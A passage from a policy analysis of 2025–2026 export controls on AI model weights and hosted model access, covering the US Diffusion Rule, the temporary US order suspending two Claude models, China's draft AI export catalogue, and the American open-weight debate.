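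The five-person firm in the California example used 3 × 10²¹ operations to fine-tune Alder 2 to find software flaws. Doing the same to Birch would use less than a sixteen-thousandth of the permitted amount. The firm could remove the refusals, keep the new weights secret and sell them abroad without a licence under 4E091. The bureau wanted to protect beneficial fine-tuning, but its limit, like the EU's one-third test, depends on the amount of training and not its effect.

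A company that exceeded the limit could still avoid the licence requirement by publishing its modified model. In principle, the rule gives developers who want to reach foreign users a reason to release weights they would otherwise keep closed.

### Was the control only symbolic?

Critics argue that these exemptions made the control largely symbolic. A foreign army could download the best open-weight model and adapt it cheaply without a licence. The developers of the strongest closed models had little wish to hand over their weights, and the bureau observed that they kept them closely held.

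The criticism is right about open-weight models, but it does not account for how closed models leave the country. American companies may store weights in foreign data centres to serve customers there well, and a thief could steal them from a poorly protected site. The rule's security conditions would have made theft harder. The bureau also wanted the most advanced weights to spread in stages, so that people had time to understand the risks and develop protections. Even a few months' delay helps with this, but the delay depends on every capable developer choosing not to publish its weights, and the rule does not influence that choice.

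### The decision not to enforce it

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), the department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations. It also promised a replacement.

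Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) reports that Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. Guidance issued the same day covered chips and training. Under it, for example, companies might need a licence to supply advanced chips if they knew the buyer would use them to train a model for a Chinese party's weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The guidance contained no substitute for the rule's licence requirement for finished weights.

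The announcement did not itself repeal the regulation, however. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the department should have submitted its decision to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to both houses and the head of GAO before the rule can take effect, and Congress can then vote to reject it.

The department replied that the rescission was only the start of a longer process and that it was free to decide how to use its enforcement powers. In May 2026 GAO accepted the first point, because the department had not yet taken the steps needed to repeal the rule. It rejected the second because the department had suspended the rule's requirements for everyone, rather than setting priorities among possible cases. The department had also told GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", which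 made it hard to present the decision as an internal matter. GAO concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that the department had to submit to Congress, and that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. Warren entered the decision in the Congressional Record (2026) six days later.

Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the bureau sent a final rule for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. The government's regulatory agenda described the withdrawn rule as rescinding parts of the Diffusion Rule and creating a simpler framework. In a mid-2026 review, the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) still described the Diffusion Rule as neither formally rescinded nor enforced.

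Non-enforcement has affected chips and weights differently. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that it partly suspended the controls on selling advanced chips to Chinese firms operating abroad. But as Miller & Chevalier note, the bureau reminded exporters in May 2026 that older rules still required licences for companies headquartered in China. Weights had no earlier classification of their own, so exporters faced no comparable licence requirement in practice.

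Exporters still face some legal risk. The law firm Pillsbury advises them to keep checking transactions against the Diffusion Rule, because the government has five years to bring a case. A developer that sent closed weights above the threshold to São Paulo in 2026 could cite the department's announcement in its defence, but it would have neither a licence nor a formal repeal.

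## The June 2026 American order restricting access to two Claude models

The 2025 export rule covered model weights but left foreigners free to use the same models through an app or API. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted that kind of use too, ordering the AI company Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic keeps the weights of both models private. The company switched both off for everyone, and the department withdrew the order 18 days later.

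### From voluntary cooperation to a licence requirement

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the order gave three federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government before release. S&P Global (2026) reports that developers could share models up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access.

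Anthropic released the two models a week later, on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check a conversation and block requests or answers that could help an attacker. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless.

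On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to give foreign nationals access to either model anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States and its own foreign staff. It faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

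Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, and the order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was therefore disabling both models for all customers but keeping its other models available. Even a passport check would have wrongly excluded lawful permanent residents, whom the export rules do not treat as foreign. The shutdown also cut off Britain's AISI while it was evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

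### The dispute over the risk

Freifeld reports for Reuters that Lutnick's letter warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models. The letter gave no technical details. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, gave a fuller explanation, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares with Anthropic's. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both the administration and Anthropic had demonstrated a grave weakness in Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. By his account, the administration imposed export controls reluctantly, as a last resort.

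In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the letter was based on an evaluation of the risks posed by the model's spread. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, makes such assessments. The government had a reason to act quickly because anyone with an account could use Fable. If its safeguards really had failed, attackers could have exploited it long before an ordinary rule took effect.

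Anthropic disputed the facts, saying that the weaknesses in the report were minor and that less capable models could find them too. This applies the marginal-risk argument to a failure of safeguards rather than to the release of a model. The company added that no tester had found a method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities, despite thousands of hours of testing by the American government, AISI and others before the launch.

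Anthropic also objected to the standard, arguing that no developer can yet make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass, so recalling every product with one narrow failure would stop nearly all new releases. It objected to the procedure too, because the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law that required a transparent process and technical grounds. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory outside testing two days before the letter arrived.

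The two sides still disagree about whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem. Anthropic defended its product with its own tests, but it named the models it had used for comparison, whereas the government published no evidence. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide ban. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being labeled a supply chain risk, which led some observers to suspect that the government was singling it out.

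### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained restricted.

Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first because the government could approve each organisation that used it, whereas Fable's users could be anyone. OpenAI's newest model also went through government review, and the company said such reviews were not sustainable.

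The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

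Anthropic also made several commitments to the government:

- early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, together with their safeguards;
- prompt notice of serious failures in those safeguards;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
- work on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners for judging how serious a bypass is. The proposed criteria are how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it requires and how easily others could find it. Such a scale might have helped in June, when the two sides were arguing about severity without an agreed measure, but it would not bind the government. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the settlement, negotiated through private letters,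 produced no published standard for what triggers a shutdown or what ends one.

The new classifier belongs to the system around the model, so the same fix would have done little for published weights.

### Does a reply release the model?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The department can send one without consulting the public first. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad.

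Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Neither relies on 4E091, the 2025 classification for closed weights, which the bureau had stopped enforcing.

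The second ground is a poor fit for the order because the regulation concerns countries such as China and Russia, while the order also covered Canadians. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the bureau a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for extending the restriction to every foreign person.

Both grounds let the department control only exports, so it must first show that giving someone access to Fable is an export. Sending controlled technology abroad is clearly an export. American law also covers "deemed exports", which means that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If a company in California gives a controlled chip design to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa, it has exported the design to India.

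Giving that engineer the weights of Mythos 5 would probably count too. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export law, since they are the technology itself. However, a control on the weights would affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including people needed to repair the safeguards, but not its customers.

Customers only send a prompt and get a reply. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating this as a "release" of the model is a considerable stretch, because customers don't see the weights, architecture, or source code. When the bureau revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily release the technology in it, and that potential access alone does not either.

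The bureau had also dealt with cloud computing in three advisory opinions:

- In 2009 it decided that renting out computing capacity is a service, not an export, and that the provider need not ask customers their nationality. Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) added two limits. Sending a customer controlled software or manuals would still be an export, and a provider still could not knowingly help with certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work.
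- In 2011 it applied the same reasoning to foreign staff who maintain a provider's servers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) explains that the provider does not need a deemed-export licence for them. Export Compliance Training Institute notes that giving such staff access to controlled technology, other than the customers' own content, could still require one.
- In 2014 it considered foreign customers who use a program on an American server without downloading it. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) found no export of software, but allowed that "there may be export of technology in this context".

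The 2014 opinion addresses the situation closest to Fable's, and its reservation helps the government a little. A customer of ordinary cloud software mostly gets back their own processed data, while Fable writes something new, which may contain information the customer did not have. The opinions are therefore strong evidence that using a model does not export the model, but weaker evidence that a reply never exports anything. Companies have relied on them for years, and the bureau still has them on its website.

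The government could also cite distillation, in which a rival laboratory trains its own model on a huge number of replies from a hosted one. Anthropic itself has often complained that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, do this to its models. If enough replies can reproduce a model's abilities, giving someone access begins to look like handing over the technology.

Harvard Law Review responds that the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's reply a release, by analogy with ordinary software. Showing a foreign person in the United States controlled source code, the human-readable code that programmers write, is a deemed export. Showing them object code, which computers run and people mostly can't read, is not, even though a skilled engineer can slowly reconstruct the source code from it.

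The analogy works well for a lawyer or programmer who asks Fable a few hundred questions, because such a customer has even less than someone with the object code, who has the whole program. It works less well for a laboratory that is distilling the model on a large scale. But large-scale distillation would justify limits on bulk use, or a ban on particular customers, rather than a licence requirement for every foreigner. The object-code exclusion also applies only to deemed exports inside the United States. For a customer in Paris, the government would have to identify something controlled that crossed the border.

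### Outputs as controlled technology

The reply itself is the best candidate for what is being exported. American export regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that this definition applies whether an engineer or an AI model wrote the information. If Fable tells a user abroad how to build a controlled radar component, the user has received that information, so nobody has to decide whether the reply released the model.

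The article describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions. The institute worked with an expert on the separate export rules for military items and found that every model produced information those rules would probably control, in at least one category of equipment. The testers did not build anything from the answers, so they could not confirm their accuracy.

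On this theory, the company that runs the model is the exporter, because it decides who gets access and which filters to apply. It could face civil penalties even if a user tricked the model. The exemption for published information would not always protect the company. A model can combine scattered public facts into guidance that nobody has published, and it gives its answer to one person rather than to the public.

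A rule like this would be very hard to follow. An expert may need hours to decide whether one document contains controlled information, and the answer can depend on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can hide. A provider cannot reliably make this judgment for millions of replies. The article therefore recommends focusing on the most sensitive technologies and considering whether foreign models already offer the same information.

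The theory also supports a narrower restriction than the June order imposed. Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify which controlled items their answers would help someone build. Harvard Law Review adds that answers the model has not yet written are at most potential access. If the danger lies in certain answers, the natural remedy is to block those answers. Rozenshtein explains that to justify cutting off all foreign users, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, the factual question the two sides never settled.

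Open-weight models fall almost entirely outside this theory. Someone in Moscow who runs a downloaded model produces the answer on their own computer, so no American company sends it to them.

### The lawsuit and the Remote Access Security Act

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Its platform depended on Anthropic's models, and its developers include Canadians working in Canada. The company asked a federal court in Washington to annul the order and said it would seek an injunction to stop enforcement in the meantime. Anthropic is not a party to the case.

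Legion argues that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main basis for American sanctions, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The sanctions law protects the free flow of "informational materials", and Legion argues that this protection applies here. That law might otherwise seem a better basis for restricting access, since American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services.

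The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. There is no known ruling on whether the order was lawful, and there may never be one, because no restriction remains for the court to annul.

Congress could settle the question. Crowell & Moring (2026) reports that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The bill's main purpose is to stop Chinese companies and other adversaries from renting advanced chips they cannot legally buy, but its wording is broader. The version in Lawler's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. The definition covers only uses that the Secretary of Commerce has determined could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

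Under that definition, a Canadian using Fable from Toronto or from an office in Chicago could need a licence, but only if the department first made the model a controlled item.

Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both see the bill as a sign that the department lacks this power, since the House would otherwise have had little reason to pass it. The inference is reasonable but not proof, because legislatures sometimes pass laws to remove doubt about a power the government may already have. The bill was still waiting for the Senate in late June, and its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, offered it as an amendment to the annual defence bill on 29 June.

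### Eighteen days and the cost of control

Fable 5 was a hosted model, so within hours of the order nobody outside Anthropic could use it. The company then changed its safeguards, the government reviewed the result, and every customer who returned got the corrected version. No authority can withdraw and correct a model this way once its weights are published.

Everyone had to lose access for this to happen, including American customers the order did not target and people using the models to defend computer networks. More notice would have given Anthropic time to check who its customers were. At least for Mythos, the department could also have started with the list of approved organisations it adopted two weeks later. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard way to evaluate such risks and the lack of proportionate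 remedies.

The episode also changed what "voluntary" means in the June executive order. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's process. This could make developers more willing to let the government test a model before release, but less willing to report a weakness in their safeguards if they expect the report to lead to a recall.

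On 13 June, the day after Lutnick's first letter, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download, use and alter the weights. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) calls the release the market's reply and argues that the shutdown taught foreign governments and businesses not to depend on American AI. The timing is weak evidence that the release was a response to the order, because a developer cannot train such a model overnight. The order may have affected how Z.ai advertised the model, though, since the company promised access without borders.

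Foreign users who lost Fable 5 could therefore download GLM-5.2 instead, and run it without a classifier and without telling anyone their nationality.

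## China's rules on public services and its draft export controls on weights

China, where GLM-5.2 was developed, regulates chatbots closely but has let its companies release the weights of their best models for free. Its main rules on generative AI, from 2023, apply to services offered to the public inside the country. In October 2026, the government proposed rules on transferring advanced models and other AI technology abroad. The proposal would still let foreigners use Chinese models through an API, the kind of access the American order had restricted in June.

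### Services offered to the public

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers the public in China a service that generates text, pictures or other content. Providers have duties concerning what their services produce, must label generated material and must file some services with the authorities. The Measures do not cover companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China.

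A laboratory that only publishes weights runs no service, so on this reading it has no duties under the Measures. If another firm downloads the weights and builds a homework helper for Chinese schoolchildren, that firm is the provider and must keep forbidden content out of the answers, even though it did not train the model. A firm that uses the same weights only to sort its own invoices has no such duties.

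Few laboratories fit the first description exactly. Z.ai, for example, publishes weights but also sells access through an API, and a model that serves the Chinese public must satisfy the content rules. This may be why Chinese models, as Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, already have some political discipline built into their weights at release. Someone with a private copy can try to train it out, as with any other refusal.

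Webster doubts that private copies of unrestricted models worry Beijing much. A dissident with such a model would still have to reach people through Chinese platforms, where users face several layers of identity checks and surveillance. Running the most capable models at full capacity can also require hardware worth millions of dollars. The government can tolerate private copies partly because it controls the networks where people would share the outputs.

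China's newer rules also regulate the product. *China's "AI ban" shakes the world*, an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang (2026), describes measures on chatbots that imitate human companions. Providers may not offer virtual romantic relationships to anyone under 18, and must remind adults every two hours that they are not talking to a person. When someone runs a companion model at home, there is no provider to send this reminder.

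### The October draft

China has long kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The ministries in charge have revised it several times since 2001. The July 2025 revision added technologies for making lithium-ion batteries, according to *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

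On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published *Announcement No. 48*, which proposes adding 40 technologies to China's export controls. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. Of the 40 technologies, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

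The ministry had earlier called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models, according to a July report cited in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). At those meetings, officials raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that people in the industry warned regulators about the effects of tighter controls.

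In answers published by the state broadcaster CCTV News (2026), a ministry spokesperson said the draft was a routine revision and was not aimed at any particular country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) instead describes it as Beijing's latest attempt to keep hold of tools it considers vital to national security and to its competition with Washington.

Nanfengchuang traces much of the policy to Manus, a Chinese start-up that made an early AI agent. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and that December Meta announced it was buying the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities began an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026. Manus announced in August that the deal had been cancelled. Export controls on technology would let the government act earlier in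 such a case, when the technology or control of the company first leaves China.

### What the draft would prohibit and restrict

One AI entry on the prohibited list covers technology for generating malicious code and making it mutate. Another covers large models offered as a service after being trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. Nanfengchuang also lists high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

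There are more restricted entries. They include AI-assisted methods for finding software vulnerabilities, designs for certain AI chips made at 14 nanometres or below, and technology for clusters of more than 10,000 accelerator chips. They also include models that are offered as a service and trained on "important data", a less sensitive category than core data.

For large models in general, the draft has three tests, and meeting any one of them is enough. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an online explainer that works through the draft's annex entry by entry, gives them as:

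- training that took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- at least two trillion parameters;
- a place in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The first figure is the same as in SB 53 and the American export rule. A Chinese developer with a model like Alder 2 (500 billion parameters, 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations) would therefore need a licence because of the model's training compute alone.

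The parameter test can cover a model that the compute test misses, because many very large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Their training therefore takes far fewer operations than their size suggests. By the usual formula, a model with two trillion parameters reaches 10²⁶ operations after about 8.3 trillion training tokens if it uses every parameter for every token, and needs more tokens if it uses only some of them. Parameters are also easier for an outsider to count than training operations, at least once the weights are public.

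The ranking test is the only one of the three based on what a model can do. It can cover a small model trained by an efficient new method, and it won't become obsolete as computing gets cheaper. But it measures how a model ranks against others, not how dangerous it is. If American companies released ten better models next month, a Chinese model could drop out of the restricted group while remaining just as useful to an attacker. Developers and officials may also disagree about which evaluations count as mainstream.

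Nanfengchuang applied the tests to four Chinese models:

| Model | Test it meets | Weights | Position under the draft, according to Nanfengchuang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Parameters | Published | No real restriction on the open version |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Parameters | Published, in an open version | No real restriction on the open version |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Parameters | Closed | No exemption for public technology |
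| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Top ten (it has 1.6 trillion parameters) | Published | No real restriction |

The ministry has not said which models meet the tests.

The entry on agents covers more than weights. An agent is covered, for instance, if it can break a job into at least 20 steps with specified accuracy, coordinate at least 60 agents at once, or choose reliably among at least 200 outside tools. A company can add some of these abilities with software around a model, so an agent's control program might need a licence even if the model inside it doesn't. Nanfengchuang considers the agent frameworks of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai the most likely to be covered.

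### How a model reaches a foreign customer

The spokesperson gave one main criterion for deciding whether a business arrangement is an export: whether restricted technology moves from inside China to somewhere outside it. The answers then sort the common arrangements for a restricted model:

| Arrangement | Treatment |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software | Not an export of the model |
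| Lightweight version running on the user's own device | Not an export of the model |
| Model installed on the developer's own cloud abroad | Export, but can qualify for an automatic licence |
| Other local installation abroad | Export, with a licence needed |

The first row settles, for Chinese companies, the question that the June order raised for Anthropic's customers. When a lawyer in Toronto prompts a model in Beijing, the lawyer gets a reply and the model stays in Beijing. In the third row, the weights leave China but the developer keeps control of them, so it can still monitor users and replace a faulty version.

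The second row fits the criterion less well, because a model that runs on a user's phone is stored there, and a skilled user can copy the file and modify it. The ministry may regard a small, compressed version as too weak to matter, but the published answers do not define "lightweight".

### Is publishing weights an export?

The announcement excludes technology already in the public domain through open source, academic papers or similar routes. The exclusion covers models that anyone could download before the draft appeared, but it does not make clear whether developers need permission to publish new models.

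The spokesperson's answers suggest that open-source release will count as an export. The spokesperson lists making AI technology open source among the technology exports that would get automatic licences, along with joint research using foreign resources and work on international standards. Publication would need no licence if it were not an export. Token Runner also concludes that new open releases are not exempt, and reports that the developer MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models under the announcement.

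Nanfengchuang gives a more relaxed reading, in which open models face no real restriction. The two readings differ less than they seem to, because all the open models in its examples were already public and are unrestricted under either. The ministry also says that, with an automatic licence, an export can go ahead more or less as soon as the company has reported it. The readings differ on whether a company must report a future release at all, and a final catalogue could still settle that either way.

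The Chinese draft would give the government more control over published weights than the American export rule, which exempts them altogether. The ministry would learn of a release beforehand and could later decide that some releases no longer qualify for automatic approval. However, neither the announcement nor the spokesperson's answers mention a safety test that a model must pass before release.

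The lenient treatment of open release is hard to reconcile with the ministry's stated reason for the controls. The spokesperson warned that non-state actors or malicious entities might obtain AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure. Such actors are unlikely to sign a licensing agreement with a Chinese company, but they can download an openly released tool. If automatic licences cover every restricted AI technology, a company could publish a tool for finding software vulnerabilities under an automatic licence, but would need ordinary permission to sell the same tool to one bank in Singapore. The company might then publish the tool to avoid needing that permission, an incentive the American rule also creates.

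The prohibited entries are a partial answer. A company can't get an automatic licence for something that nobody may export, so publishing a purpose-built malware generator would presumably be illegal. The status of a general model that can also write malware is less clear. If the ministry judges a technology by its purpose, as the British offence on abuse-image models does, the prohibition would not cover such a model. If it judges a technology by what it can do, the prohibition could cover many of the models that the ministry wants companies to share.

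### Kimi K3 and a foreign version of it

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was then the largest open model in the world, according to Science and Technology Daily (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would take up 5.6 terabytes, 28 times as much as Alder's.

K3 is well above the two-trillion threshold, so it would be a restricted technology if Moonshot had kept it private. Because the weights were public almost three months before the draft appeared, the exclusion for public technology should cover them. If Moonshot had waited until November, it would apparently have had to register the release, and under the final catalogue it would need an automatic licence.

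Suppose a company in São Paulo downloads K3, removes its refusals, trains it to find software flaws and sells the result in Brazil. Adapting Chinese models is common. Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Cheung and Wang cite a count of more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face.

The Brazilian version probably falls outside the draft. It was built from weights that were already public, and the modified weights never met the ministry's criterion of moving from China to another country. The spokesperson did not discuss foreign modifications, and neither the answers nor the announcement includes controls like the American ones on re-export from one foreign country to another. However, the Interim Measures would apply if the company offered its model to the public in China.

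But if a company in Shanghai makes the same modifications and sends the private weights to São Paulo, it needs a licence on a plain reading of the draft. The original K3 is public, but the modified version isn't, and it still has about 2.8 trillion parameters, however little training the company added. European and American lawmakers set thresholds for modification that ordinary fine-tuning never reaches, whereas a parameter count includes all the parameters inherited from the original model.

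The Shanghai company might get around this by sending only a small adapter file, with far fewer than two trillion parameters, and letting the customer combine it with a downloaded copy of K3. The ministry could reply that the combination should count because the adapter is useless without K3, or it could rely on the separate entry for finding vulnerabilities. The draft's published explanations do not address this issue.

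### The duty already in force

Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the Ministry of Commerce before exporting any technology on the draft list. The duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect, and it includes exports that had begun but were not complete. Companies have to judge for themselves whether a technology is covered. They must register if:

- they transfer ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent;
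- they license technology in China for use abroad;
- the owner of the technology, or whoever actually controls it, becomes a foreign party;
- the ministry tells them to register for some other reason.

The third item would cover a sale like that of Manus. The second fits an open release best, since an open licence allows foreigners to use the model. But the ministry asks for the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price, and a developer uploading a file to a public hub can't name the people who will download it. MiniMax's registration suggests that companies can satisfy the ministry anyway.

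Through registration, the ministry learns which technologies companies want to send abroad, and to whom, before it decides on the final list. Registration is not a licence, and the announcement does not require companies to wait for approval before exporting.

The public could comment until 15 November. As of early December, there was no sign of a final catalogue or an amended draft, so the thresholds are still proposals. The registration duty continues to apply.

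### Has Beijing decided?

Two analyses from August 2026, before the draft, differ on where Chinese policy on open weights is heading. Cheung and Wang think Beijing is moving towards "tiered governance", in which companies could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance openness against control.

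Cheung and Wang rely partly on a debate among Chinese scholars. At a roundtable convened by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Developers would file basic open-source technology with regulators. Frontier technology would face real export controls and a security assessment. Developers could not in principle open-source core technology affecting national security, except perhaps in a limited and closely controlled way. By late July the state broadcaster was explaining similar ideas to the public through a commentary account it runs.

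Another scholar, Huang Li, proposes a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could be used to find system vulnerabilities or to work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons. This is the Chinese proposal most directly concerned with grave misuse, but it would also be the hardest to apply. Someone would have to establish what a model can do after hostile fine-tuning, and a ban on anything that helps find vulnerabilities could cover most good programming models.

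Beijing has strong reasons to favor open weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Publishing weights lets developers around the world improve Chinese models, and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to them. It also wins users abroad who would not trust a Chinese API. At home, banks, ministries and the army can run a published model offline on confidential data, and no provider can cut them off. At the May roundtable, Gu Lingyun of Peking University described open weights as digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty, but worried that nobody can trace the files once people have modified and shared them.

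A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little. The engineer said that most people lack the computing power to use the largest models to threaten China, and that the United States has enough but already has better models. This argument is plausible for a model as large as K3, though the engineer works for a company that benefits from open release. It is weaker for criminals, who may need only a few rented machines, and for the smaller models that other developers will train to imitate K3.

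The October draft partly supports Cheung and Wang's account. It divides technology into free, restricted and prohibited groups, much as Chen proposed. But Chen's scheme would require a security assessment for the middle group, while the draft would automatically license open releases in that group. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes analysts who defend the draft as a way to stop core technology from leaking out, but automatically approving the publication of a frontier model does little for that aim.

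Webster's view fits this combination better. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for "security and controllability", and the Interim Measures commit the state to emphasizing development and security equally. The draft would create a way to stop an open release without using it yet. Beijing does not need the catalogue to do this. Webster points out that it can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights by legal or other means, and infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

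Webster thinks China is more likely to change its approach because of a growing cyber threat to its own interests than because of a threat to Communist Party rule. British and American government testers had rated recent Chinese models as significantly behind in hacking ability. If a later model closes that gap, officials would have to decide whether to grant its automatic licence before seeing what others could do with the weights.

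## The 2026 American dispute over open-weight models

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 alarmed American officials and started a debate over how the United States should treat published weights. On 24 July, a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft urged policymakers in an open letter to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that nobody can withdraw weights after releasing them, and that all sufficiently capable models should undergo safety testing before release. Neither side asked for a ban. The proposals that followed differ mainly in whether they would bind a model's developer, its users, or the companies that store and run it for others.

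### The letter and the reply

Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. The signatories admit that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose prohibition, arguing that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers' and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They prefer protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That preference is hard to reconcile with their admission, because regulators who wait until a published model has demonstrably caused harm can no longer restrict that model, only later ones.

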